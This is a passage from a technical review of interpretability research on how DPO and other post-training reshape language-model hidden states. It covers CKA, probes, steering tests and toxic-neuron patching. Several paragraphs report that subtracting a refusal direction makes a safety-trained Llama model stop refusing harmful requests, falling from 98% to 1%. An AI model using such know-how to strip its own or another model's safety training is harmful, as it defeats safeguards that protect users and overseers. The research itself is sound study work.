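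Both scores are high, but lower than those of the six models that Zhang and colleagues class as supervised fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B. Those six scored between 0.995 and 0.999, although developers had trained some of them on hundreds of billions of tokens. Because tulu-2-dpo-7b went through SFT before DPO, its 0.926 combines the effects of both stages. The other six scores make it less likely that SFT caused most of the drop, but they don't rule it out, because the training data differed.

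A small drop in CKA can also reflect a much larger change in the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model's centred table changes by a fraction ε of its overall size, CKA falls by at most 2ε², so a 10% change lowers it by no more than 0.02. An average score of 0.926 therefore means that the table changed by at least 19% in at least one layer. A constant offset would leave the centred table unchanged, so that model must have changed in some other way during SFT, DPO or both.

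*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a much larger effect in late layers. It compares models trained from the same checkpoint by different methods, using 100 school math problems from GSM8K. CKA between models trained with SFT and those trained with RIFT, a related method, was above 0.99. In comparisons involving DPO, CKA fell in the final third of the layers, to about 0.45 for Qwen3-4B and 0.62 for Llama-3.2-3B. The DPO models also solved more GSM8K problems than the others, so the divergence wasn't simply a loss of ability.

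These figures compare two trained models with each other, not a DPO model with its starting point. We can still roughly estimate the DPO model's change from its starting point, because CKA is the cosine of an angle and these angles obey the triangle inequality. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a CKA of about 0.94 between the base and SFT models in the last layer of OLMo2-32B. If the other model in the DPO comparison stayed that close to its starting point and had a CKA of 0.45 with the DPO model, the DPO model's CKA with that same starting point would be at most 0.73. The two studies used different models, so this estimate only illustrates how far DPO may have moved the late layers.

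Hidden states also change most in the late layers after other kinds of fine-tuning. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and SFT models stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell after that. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, across four models and all its fine-tuning tasks. D-STEER's emphasis on the upper layers fits this pattern and doesn't identify a mechanism specific to preference training.

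Training on rewards or preferences doesn't always disturb the geometry of hidden states. *PRISM* (2026) compares three models before and after a reinforcement learning stage and reports a CKA above 0.998 at every layer. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two models from a reinforcement learning pipeline scored only 0.62 and 0.75 against Llama-2-7B. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since one averages hidden states over tokens and the other uses only the last token. But the gap between their results suggests that the training run and the measurement method matter at least as much as the type of algorithm.

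### Probes and directions before and after training

CKA summarises the whole arrangement of prompts, so it can miss a change in one concept that matters for behaviour. Probes test concepts one at a time. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes to distinguish preferred from rejected responses in several versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Accuracy was mostly similar in the pretrained models and the preference-trained versions, though slightly higher before preference training for Llama and slightly higher after it for Gemma and Qwen. Accuracy varied more with the dataset. It peaked above 75% on Nectar but levelled off around 60% on Anthropic HH, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

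The pretrained models' hidden states therefore already contained much of the information that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. This fits Raina and colleagues' view that DPO leaves existing knowledge in place, but is weak evidence that the geometry of the hidden states stayed the same, because Galatolo and Beloucif trained a new probe for each model. A new probe can be just as accurate after the hidden states have been shifted, rotated or stretched.

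They also measured the distance between the average hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. On standard preference datasets, this distance was up to 40% larger after SFT and preference training than in the pretrained models. On a dataset of preferences from culturally diverse annotators, it shrank or disappeared. A constant offset can't change the distance because it moves both averages equally. A general lengthening of the hidden states could explain the increase but not the decrease. So training must have moved the preferred and rejected responses differently on at least one of these kinds of data. The trained models had also been through SFT, so the results don't show how much of this change came from DPO.

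*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the directions for truthfulness and refusal survive post-training. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and with Meta's Instruct version, which went through every training stage. The truthfulness direction, computed as the average hidden state on true statements minus the average on false ones, was very similar in all three models. On six sets of statements, probes from the base model and probes from the Instruct model differed by less than 4 percentage points in how accurately they classified the Instruct model's hidden states. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model also flipped its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the Instruct model's own.

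The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues obtained it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The base model's version had a very low cosine with the other two. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states reduced this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8% of them.

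Du and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they patched hidden states between models judging factual statements. States from the base model nearly always worked in the trained models, but states from the trained models often failed in the base model. They conclude that training keeps the old representations of knowledge usable and also develops new ones. If so, "largely unchanged" may describe truthfulness in these models well, but it doesn't describe refusal, which is one of the behaviours that safety training aims to change.

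Their comparison can't show whether DPO caused these changes. The Instruct model went through several kinds of training, and the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, so it isn't an earlier stage of the Instruct model. The Tülu 3 developers also released the checkpoint they made by applying DPO to their SFT model. Comparing the truthfulness and refusal directions in the SFT and DPO checkpoints would isolate the effect of DPO.

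## Adding and subtracting the direction: what interpolation and inversion tests show

Raina and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states in two ways, because measuring shifts can't show whether the component those shifts share affects what the model writes. They conclude that a single direction can both induce and undo the effects of DPO. But much of what they observed follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, so it is weak evidence of what DPO changed inside the model.

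### The two tests in D-STEER

For the interpolation test, Raina and colleagues added λv to the original model's final hidden states, where v is the embedding difference e(preferred) − e(rejected) and λ ran from −1 to 1, and generated text from the altered states. They scored the text with G-Eval, which uses a language model as a judge, with a toxicity classifier, and with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with reference responses. As λ increased, G-Eval scores rose and toxicity fell until the improvement levelled off. At larger values of λ, word overlap declined and the responses drifted away from the prompt.

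In the inversion test, Raina and colleagues subtracted λv⋆ from the DPO model's final states, where v⋆ is an average over the dataset. The G-Eval score, the accuracy of a preference classifier and the rate of agreement with the DPO model all fell steadily as λ grew. Around λ = 1, they report, the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

The interpolation and inversion tests use different vectors, although the paper presents their results as opposite effects of one direction that together establish its causal role. The interpolation test uses a difference of output embeddings, while the inversion test uses v⋆, which the paper elsewhere defines as the mean shift. The two vectors may also have very different lengths, so λ = 1 may not produce the same amount of movement in both tests.

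Raina and colleagues froze the output embeddings, so v is the same before and after training. Anyone could run the interpolation test without training a DPO model, so its success isn't evidence of what DPO changed.

They also don't say which tokens they compute v from when the responses are long, or whether each prompt has its own v. Elsewhere in the paper they compute it separately for each prompt. If they did so here, each v would contain part of the right answer to its prompt. They don't report comparing v with any other vector in either test.

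D-STEER also claims that two earlier papers, cited as Zou et al. (2023) and Pan et al. (2025), had already restored a base model's behaviour by subtracting a vector from a DPO model's hidden states, but the references don't support this. The preprint number for the first leads to Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which is about generating very long texts. The number for the second leads to Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), *Layer by Layer*, a study of supervised instruction tuning, and a search for the cited title found no such paper.

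Raina and colleagues may have meant *Representation Engineering* (2023), whose lead author is also called Zou, and the study of refusal training by Pan and colleagues. *Representation Engineering* adds and subtracts vectors for concepts such as honesty, but it gets them by contrasting prompts within one model, not by comparing a model before and after DPO. Pan and colleagues removed the direction of largest change from a safety-trained Llama model, which then stopped refusing. This doesn't show that subtraction undoes DPO either, because a model that no longer refuses doesn't necessarily write what the original model would have written.

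### A vector added just before the output embeddings

With the notation of the earlier derivation, in which h is the final hidden state after normalisation, the logit of token z after the intervention is

(h + λv) · e(z) = h · e(z) + λ v · e(z).

The last term doesn't contain h, so it gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the prompt or position. An experimenter could produce exactly the same text by storing one number per token and adding it to the logits, without changing the hidden states.

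If v is the embedding difference, the bonus for the preferred token exceeds the bonus for the rejected one by λ|v|², which is positive for any positive λ, regardless of the model or its training. In the earlier toy model, "Sorry" starts 1 logit behind "Sure", and adding v = (−1, 1) puts it 1 ahead. So scores must improve at first if the evaluator prefers responses that contain such tokens.

The bias also explains the decline at larger λ. Suppose it raises "Sorry" by 3 logits relative to every other token. If "Sure" led by 1 at the start of an answer to a dangerous request, the model now begins with "Sorry". If "Paris" led "Sorry" by 12 after "The capital of France is", it still leads by 9 and the output doesn't change. With a bias of 13, however, the model completes the sentence with "Sorry". A small bias changes the output only where the leading tokens were already close, but a large one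 changes it even where the context strongly favors another token, which Raina and colleagues call oversteering.

If v was added before the final normalisation, the rescaling makes the size of the bias vary with the context but doesn't change the relative sizes of the bonuses for different tokens, so the conclusion is much the same.

A fixed bias can still have large effects on whole responses. Once a response begins with "Sorry", the model completes the refusal without further help from the bias. Changing the last layer's output at one token affects later tokens only through the text, because attention doesn't read that output. A successful interpolation there would therefore show that the original model could already write the preferred kind of response and only needed to be made more likely to start it. This would fit the common view that preference training mostly brings out abilities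 a model already has.

A fixed bias can't change which prompts the model is most inclined to refuse. For example, if the original model's log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" are −1 for a bomb recipe and −3 for a chemistry question, adding 2 to both makes the model refuse the bomb recipe and answer the chemistry question. If the values are swapped, adding 2 makes it refuse only the chemistry question, and adding 4 makes it refuse both. No value of λ would then make it refuse only the bomb recipe, although a DPO model could easily learn to do so.

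*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves a limited equivalence between steering and preference training: one step of gradient descent on a preference loss equals steering with a coefficient equal to the learning rate, provided the step adjusts the hidden states directly. Real training adjusts the weights instead, and the resulting shift in the hidden states can point in a different direction, as discussed earlier. The proof also covers only a single step, while DPO training takes thousands.

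### What subtraction guarantees

The inversion test does use the trained model, but part of its outcome is also guaranteed in advance. With frozen output embeddings, the final hidden state fully determines the next-token probabilities, so subtracting each prompt's own shift would restore the original model's prediction exactly. This holds for any kind of training, even training that completely reorganised the earlier layers.

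Subtracting the mean shift goes most of the way there whenever the shifts are nearly parallel. If a prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.94 with the mean shift, and the mean shift is as long as the part of the prompt's shift that lies along it, the squared distance to the original state falls by a factor of

1 − 0.94² = 0.116.

Subtracting the direction removes about 88% of the squared distance, whether one neuron or a hundred thousand produced the shift. Given the cosines in D-STEER, we should expect a large recovery, so it isn't independent evidence of how DPO works.

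The test adds some information because the state is still 34% as far from the original as it was before the subtraction, and this remaining difference could have affected behaviour. If the outputs return to those of the original model, the difference didn't matter much for those outputs. This would support claim (b), that the shared part of the shifts carries the change in behaviour. Raina and colleagues don't specify the token positions where they measured and subtracted v⋆. The result would be more impressive if they measured it at the end of the prompts and subtracted it at every token of the response, since the cosines don't guarantee that the same vector fits both.

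Their metrics make it hard to tell whether the outputs return to those of the original model. Agreement with the DPO model and the quality score both fall if a vector damages the text in any way. Even if the G-Eval score equals the original model's, the responses may differ, because two models can get the same average by doing well on different prompts. To demonstrate reversal, an experimenter has to compare the altered model's predictions with the original model's.

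### When the size of the shift varies with the prompt

After analysing the singular values, Raina and colleagues describe the shift for a prompt x as approximately α(x)v⋆, where the number α(x) can differ between prompts. Both of their tests use the same λ for every prompt, so neither tests this version of the claim.

The difference can be large even when all the shifts are parallel. For example, if DPO moves the hidden states for dangerous requests by 5 units and those for soup recipes by 1 unit along the same direction, the mean shift over equal numbers of each is 3 units. Subtracting it from the DPO model leaves the dangerous requests 2 units from their original states and pushes the soup recipes 2 units past theirs, twice as far away as before. Adding it to the original model moves the dangerous requests three-fifths as far as DPO did and the soup recipes three times as far.

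The direction v⋆ doesn't determine its multiple, α(x). The network must compute α(x) before the last layer's output, since that output already contains the result. DPO may have taught the network to recognise dangerous requests, or it may have connected an existing ability to recognise them to the output.

*Representation Engineering* identifies the same limitation in ordinary steering. Its simplest method adds a fixed vector, which pushes the hidden states the same way for every input. An alternative runs the same input with two contrasting prompts and uses the difference between the resulting hidden states, so the vector changes with the input. The paper reports that this version works significantly better. That result concerns concepts such as honesty, not DPO, but it suggests that context dependence is worth measuring.

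### What a successful test leaves open

If both tests had used the mean shift and passed with a better metric, they would show that adding the vector at the last layer is enough to produce the measured behaviour and that subtracting it reverses that behaviour. They wouldn't show that no other vector works. In the toy model, the perpendicular vectors (0, 2) and (−2, 0) both raise "Sorry" by 2 logits relative to "Sure" when added. They affect other tokens differently, but a score based on refusals may not detect this. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors that change the difference between two logits by a given amount form a 4,095-dimensional space.

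Experiments with trained steering vectors also suggest that quite different interventions can get similar scores. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, trained vectors on preference pairs for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. On tests of power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination, vectors that could change only 10 to 30% of the numbers in the hidden state had at least 97% of the effect of unrestricted vectors. The restricted vectors may have kept the most important entries of the unrestricted ones, so this result does not prove that the directions were far apart.

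The tests also cannot show where in the model the change began. The final hidden state contains the sum of what every layer has added, so a vector added at that point can imitate a change that began in any of them.

Patching experiments show how an intervention can work without revealing what the model normally does. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) construct a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is always x. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

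The input 1 has the hidden state (1, 0, 1). Patching in the state for the input 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), changes this to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output the network gives for the input 5, but the patch produces it through the second number, which the network never uses on real inputs. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a change in the second.

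Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences about Mary and John in which John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They patched in activations from prompts with the order of the names reversed, aiming to make the model choose "John". Patching one MLP layer's whole activation instead increased the lead of "Mary" over "John" by an average of 8%. Patching only one direction within that activation, which they had found by optimisation, reduced the lead by 47%. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5%.

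Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues also point out that rotating the coordinates of their small network makes the supposedly false direction the genuine one. So the term "illusion" may be too strong. But the contrast between the whole layer and the single direction is a good reason to check an intervention against what the component normally does.

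Makelov and colleagues argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this problem, and D-STEER's tests take place there. But the interpolation test has a related weakness, because the output responds strongly to a push along e(preferred) − e(rejected) even if DPO barely moved the hidden states in that direction. Measuring how far the actual DPO shifts extend along v, and comparing that with the distance the test needed, would address this.

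### Moving between whole sets of weights

Smooth interpolation and easy reversal do not establish that the change inside the model is simple, though Raina and colleagues regard them as signs that it is. Interpolating between the weights of two models shows why. Let θ₀ be all the weights of a model before preference training and θ₁ all the weights afterwards. Intermediate models have weights θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), where t runs from 0 to 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* that such models usually get reward scores between those of the original and trained models.

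They then went past the trained model by setting t above 1, a method they call ExPO. It improved all twelve DPO and RLHF models they tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4. The length-adjusted score of tulu-2-dpo-70b rose from 21.2% to 25.7%. A model they had trained with DPO on only a fifth of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3% with ExPO, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all of it.

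These experiments change the model's behaviour by moving its weights along a single line, but any two sets of weights define a line. The difference θ₁ − θ₀ can involve every weight in the model. Setting t back to 0 restores the original weights, which undoes the training completely, however complicated its effects were.

The hidden states needn't move along one direction either. Suppose training adds the identity matrix to W in a one-layer network with h = Wx. Adding a fraction t of that change moves the hidden state for the input (1, 0) by (t, 0) and the state for (0, 1) by (0, t). Both shifts grow smoothly and reverse perfectly, but they stay perpendicular. A smooth response to λ is therefore not evidence that a change has only one dimension.

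ExPO can also cause a problem similar to oversteering. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation can amplify unwanted features that the model learned in training, such as a tendency to write longer answers. For the model trained on a fifth of the data, the win rate rose by 14.2 points before adjusting for length and by 8.4 points after. Pushing a model further in the direction of its training commonly raises alignment scores while making another quality worse, whether or not that direction is a single vector in the hidden states.

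### Behaviour without belief?

Raina and colleagues also use these tests to support their wider conclusion that DPO changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs. They reason that a change must be shallow if one subtraction can reverse it.

But being able to reverse a change doesn't show that it was shallow. Any change to a hidden state can be reversed by subtracting it, even a change to whatever in a model comes closest to a belief. A change along one direction can also be deep. Du and colleagues, who compared base and post-trained models, flipped models' judgements of whether statements were true by adding a single truthfulness direction. So finding that DPO acts along one direction doesn't show that it leaves the model's beliefs unchanged.

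The tests also don't measure belief. Raina and colleagues list TruthfulQA among their metrics but give no score for it in their account of the interpolation and inversion results. A more relevant experiment would test how a model uses what DPO has taught it. Suppose DPO trains a model to prefer answers that call a certain mushroom poisonous. The experimenter could then ask it for a dinner menu, a first-aid guide and an explanation of why someone fell ill. If the model calls the mushroom poisonous when asked directly but puts it on the menu, the training has affected little beyond one kind of answer. If it leaves the mushroom off the menu and explains the illness correctly, it becomes much harder to argue that DPO changed only the model's behavior and not its beliefs.

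In their conclusion, Raina and colleagues propose a similar test, which checks that a model's beliefs stay stable across paraphrases and counterfactual questions. They also cite work in which aligned models fail under adversarial prompts. Such failures are evidence that training has generalised poorly, regardless of how many directions DPO changes in the hidden states. The claim that DPO changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs has to rest on this kind of evidence, because the vector tests have almost no bearing on it.

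### A stronger set of tests

The first controls added to these tests should be vectors of the same length as the mean shift. A random vector is the weakest control because, in 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any particular direction is typically about 0.016, so it will hardly affect the choice between two given tokens. Vectors from other training runs on the same model are stronger controls. They could come from the supervised and shuffled-label runs proposed earlier, or from DPO on an unrelated dataset. D-STEER began with a pretrained model, so any vector that made the model answer like an assistant might raise its G-Eval score.

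Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include a control of this kind in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They build a steering vector from the difference between two groups of examples, as usual, but assign the examples to the groups at random. Their main experiment compares 23 methods of controlling a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Any method that intervened on hidden states and produced more of the target behaviour than a prompt did also caused more side effects overall. A vector that matches DPO's alignment score may therefore differ from the DPO model in other respects, so an interpolation test should compare the two on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety at the same level of alignment.

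Next, the experimenter should add only the remainder to each prompt's original hidden state. The remainder is the DPO shift minus its component along the mean shift. If the model then behaves much like the original model, the shared direction probably accounts for most of the change. If it starts to refuse dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones, the remainder contains an important part of the change DPO made. Swapping remainders between prompts would show whether the effect depends on each prompt receiving its own remainder.

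Recovery curves extend this to more directions. The experimenter finds the leading singular directions of the shifts on one set of prompts, then, on new prompts, adds the part of each shift that lies along the first 1, 2, 5 or 20 of them. With one direction, this tests the loose version of the single-direction claim, because each prompt keeps its own multiple. Using the same multiple for every prompt tests the strict version. The curve must reach full recovery with enough directions, so the evidence comes from how quickly it rises and whether it lies above a curve for randomly chosen directions.

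Recovery needs a better measure than an average score. One option is the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the DPO model's at each token of the same text. If the divergence between the original and DPO models averages 0.40, and adding one direction to the original model reduces it to 0.10, that direction accounts for 75% of the difference by this measure. The results should also be broken down by token, because most tokens in a response are easy to predict under either model, and a good average could hide a failure at the few that determine whether the model helps.

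An experimenter can also use these predictions to test the strict version without access to hidden states. Adding a fixed vector after the final normalisation changes the log-odds between a given pair of tokens by the same amount in every context. The experimenter can calculate how much DPO changed the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure", or of any other pair, in thousands of contexts. If the output embeddings were frozen and the change varies widely, DPO didn't add a fixed vector to the normalised state.

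The prompts should include cases that require opposite behaviour. Im and Li's persona task is a good candidate, and so are pairs of dangerous and harmless questions about the same chemicals. Studies should report results for individual prompts as well as averages. Doan and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which the effect of steering varied greatly between samples and depended mostly on the dataset. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also urges caution about associating high-level behaviours with a direction.

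Finally, the experimenter should repeat the tests at several layers. A fixed vector in a middle layer can have different effects on different prompts, because attention heads and neurons in later layers respond to the context. The single-direction account could therefore fail at the last layer and still be right about an earlier one. The middle layers are a sensible place to look, because in the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B that Zhao and colleagues studied, hidden states became task-specific mainly in layers 10 to 15.

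Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later components compensated when an experimenter disabled an earlier one. Subtracting a direction in an earlier layer, such as layer 15, might therefore leave the DPO model's behaviour intact even though the model normally relies on that direction. To detect this, the experimenter can record the later layers' outputs after the subtraction and check whether they have changed in a way that restores what was removed.

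## Reducing toxicity: a few neurons or all of them

Studies of toxicity have followed DPO's effect down to individual neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, concluded that DPO steers hidden states away from the regions that activate a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues later found that these neurons account for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity. (Andrew Lee is an author of both papers.)

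### The offset in GPT-2 Medium

Lee and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each. To find a toxicity direction, they trained a probe on last-layer hidden states, using 561,808 comments labeled for toxicity. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Many of these neurons promote insults, swear words or sexual terms when active.

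The DPO data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations in the ordinary way. It generated the rejected ones while a method called PPLM pushed its activations towards what the toxicity probe classifies as toxic. After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts that provoke extremely toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

The toxic value vectors barely changed, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier versions. The neurons' activations fell because the hidden states reaching them had moved. Lee and colleagues plotted the hidden states at layer 19 on two axes, the mean shift and the states' leading principal component. The states moved consistently along the mean shift, and the most toxic neuron in that layer became less active. Layers 12, 13 and 18 showed similar shifts.

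These plots suggest a shared offset well before the output, whereas D-STEER's cosines cover only the final layer. But the plots are weaker evidence than cosines, because they show only two axes and hide any movement in the other 1,022 dimensions. All the prompts also required the same change, so the plots can't show whether activations on harmless prompts would shift by the same amount.

Lee and colleagues traced the offset to small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset, but they can still produce it because GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector changes by −0.01 along the offset and its neuron has an activation of −0.1, the neuron's output moves by +0.001 along the offset. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so thousands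 of such changes could add up to nearly the same vector for every prompt. Lee and colleagues ask whether training only the bias terms, constants that the model adds for every input, would have the same effect.

Their account of GPT-2 therefore combines many small weight changes, one offset, and a few toxic neurons that the offset silences. They did not find the same pattern of weight changes in Llama-2-7B. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, and both were lower in the toxic neurons after DPO. The difference between the models may come from their activation functions. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons had negative average activations, compared with about half in three models with gated neurons like Llama's. Gated models therefore have fewer neurons that could supply a constant offset in this way.

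To test their account, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors kᵢ of seven toxic neurons by 10 in the DPO-trained GPT-2. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. This shows that the model kept the ability to write toxic text, but not that DPO worked by reducing the activations of those seven neurons. If a neuron's dot product with the hidden state was 0.5 before DPO and 0.3 afterwards, multiplying kᵢ by 10 raises it to 3, six times its original value. Seven neurons at that strength could make the model toxic again even if DPO had reduced toxicity mostly through other neurons. In Llama-2, turning toxic neurons back on raised toxicity from 0.138 to between 0.217 and 0.244, still well below the original 0.359.

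### Measuring each neuron's contribution

Yang and colleagues tested how much of the reduction came from toxic neurons. They used the same 24,576 pairs to train GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO. They set β to 0.1 and added a separate KL penalty, which they tuned to preserve the models' language quality. This penalty may have made the changes smaller than they would be under standard DPO. For each model, they also trained a toxicity probe on last-layer hidden states. The probes were between 91% and 96% accurate.

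They then calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe changed. If w is the probe's weight vector, the reduction for neuron i is

Δᵢ = (mᵢ vᵢ before DPO − mᵢ vᵢ after DPO) · w/|w|

where mᵢ is the neuron's activation, averaged over the 1,199 toxic prompts and 20 generated tokens for each, and vᵢ is its value vector. A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron writes less toxicity into the residual stream after DPO, or more of its opposite.

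To measure the effect on behaviour, Yang and colleagues patched the DPO model's average activations for chosen neurons into the original model. They scored the resulting text with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier.

Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe recovered 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching a narrower set, containing only neurons whose value vectors clearly promote toxic words, recovered 20% in GPT-2 (59 neurons) and no more than 2% in the other models (3 to 14 neurons each).

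Other estimates of how much of the toxicity reduction comes from toxic neurons depend on the measure. *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* gives 4.9%, based on projections onto a probe. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives 31.8%, from ablating the most toxic neurons. Ablation usually sets an activation to zero, which can change it more than DPO did. By all these estimates, toxic neurons account for less than half of the reduction.

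The patching results are strong evidence that DPO doesn't work mainly by lowering the activations of the most toxic neurons. They are weaker evidence against other explanations that involve only a few neurons, because a neuron can matter without having a high cosine with the probe. Yang and colleagues also ranked neurons by Δᵢ, but they don't give toxicity scores for patching only the first few hundred in that ranking. Those scores would show whether a different small set of neurons could account for most of the reduction in toxicity.

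### Four groups of neurons

DPO changed activations throughout the MLPs, although the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their pre-DPO versions. Between 52% and 58% of neurons reduced their contribution along the probe's direction, and the rest increased it. Within each layer these opposing changes mostly cancelled, leaving a net reduction that tended to grow in later layers. Yang and colleagues note that this growth may be partly due to their use of a probe from the last layer.

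They divided the neurons that reduced their contribution into four groups. The first letter of each label says whether the value vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and the second says whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N). In the examples below, each value vector has a component of 0.5 or −0.5 along the probe, and each neuron's contribution falls by 0.01:

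- TP: the activation falls from 0.30 to 0.28, so the contribution goes from 0.15 to 0.14.
- TN: the activation falls from −0.10 to −0.12, so the contribution goes from −0.05 to −0.06.
- AP: the activation rises from 0.30 to 0.32, so the contribution goes from −0.15 to −0.16.
- AN: the activation rises from −0.10 to −0.08, so the contribution goes from 0.05 to 0.04.

Lee and colleagues had considered only TP neurons. Yang and colleagues added the groups to the patch one at a time. The percentages below come from their toxicity scores, with DPO's reduction as 100%.

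| Neurons patched into the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| TP | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| TP and AN | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| TP, AN and TN | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

(The Mistral figures use the DPO score of 0.191 in the paper's main results. An appendix gives 0.221, which would raise the last figure to 129%.)

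The effects of the groups don't add up. In Mistral, the TP group contains about 70,000 neurons but recovers less than the 256 most toxic neurons do. In Llama, adding AP to the other three groups doubles the recovery. Yang and colleagues give results for patching the groups in only one order, so the increases don't measure each group's importance. AP might have recovered less if they had patched it first.

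Patching all four groups reduces toxicity, but it also fails to reproduce some of DPO's side effects. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1.94 to 2.69, so the model predicted ordinary text less well. Patching left log perplexity at 1.94. However, patching lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, from 0.225 to 0.207, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221.

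### What the grouping builds in

Some of the regularities in these groups follow from their definition. Any neuron with a positive Δᵢ must belong to one of the four, unless a value is exactly zero, so we would find the same four groups for any direction and any kind of training. Yang and colleagues also observe that activations fell in the neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away from it. Since the value vectors hardly changed, Δᵢ can be positive only if the activation moved in that way.

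Choosing neurons by the sign of Δᵢ also makes the patching test more likely to succeed. Suppose DPO changes 10,000 neurons at random, so that half raise their contribution along the probe by 0.01 and half lower it by 0.01. The net change is zero, but patching only the 5,000 neurons that lowered their contribution reduces the total by 50. The patched model could become much less toxic even though the neurons' changes had no net effect in the DPO model.

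This may be why patching the four groups outperformed DPO in two of the models. Yang and colleagues suggest that patching did better because it left out the neurons that increased toxicity. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. Together the two experiments show that moving along the probe direction can lower or raise toxicity. They don't show how much of DPO's effect the MLPs produce overall. Measuring that would require patching all the MLP neurons at once, and Yang and colleagues report no result for this.

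The individual changes look nearly random. The correlation between how much a neuron's activation fell and the neuron's cosine similarity with the probe was 0.001 in Llama and no more than 0.004 in any model. Unrelated random numbers for Llama's 458,752 neurons would typically give a correlation of about 0.0015, positive or negative. Yang and colleagues call the activation changes "largely random" in their appendix, which fits poorly with their description of DPO as delicately balancing opposing effects.

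A net reduction is still possible, because a very slight bias can add up over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Most of the reduction could also come from a minority of neurons with large changes or long value vectors, or from changes in the attention layers, which the patching leaves out.

Another limit is that the patches use average activations. If DPO lowers a neuron's activation on one kind of prompt but not on another, the patch imposes the same average on both, so the experiment can't show whether DPO made the model respond differently to different prompts. It does suggest that a change that doesn't depend on the prompt can greatly reduce toxicity on this set.

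Yang and colleagues' description of the patch is somewhat unclear. Taken literally, it means they held about half of the MLP neurons at constant values for every token. That should make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, yet log perplexity hardly changed. The result would be easier to explain if they had instead added the average change to each neuron's normal activation.

### How far one direction goes

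Yang and colleagues also tried steering, subtracting a fixed multiple of the probe's weight vector from the original model's last-layer hidden states at every token. They treated this as a baseline, but it bears directly on the single-direction account. In GPT-2, steering lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.310, which is 70% of the reduction DPO achieved by lowering it to 0.210. The table gives this percentage for each model, along with the log perplexities.

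| Model | Toxicity: original / DPO / steered | Share of DPO's reduction | Log perplexity: original / DPO / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 / 0.210 / 0.310 | 70% | 3.08 / 3.15 / 3.19 |
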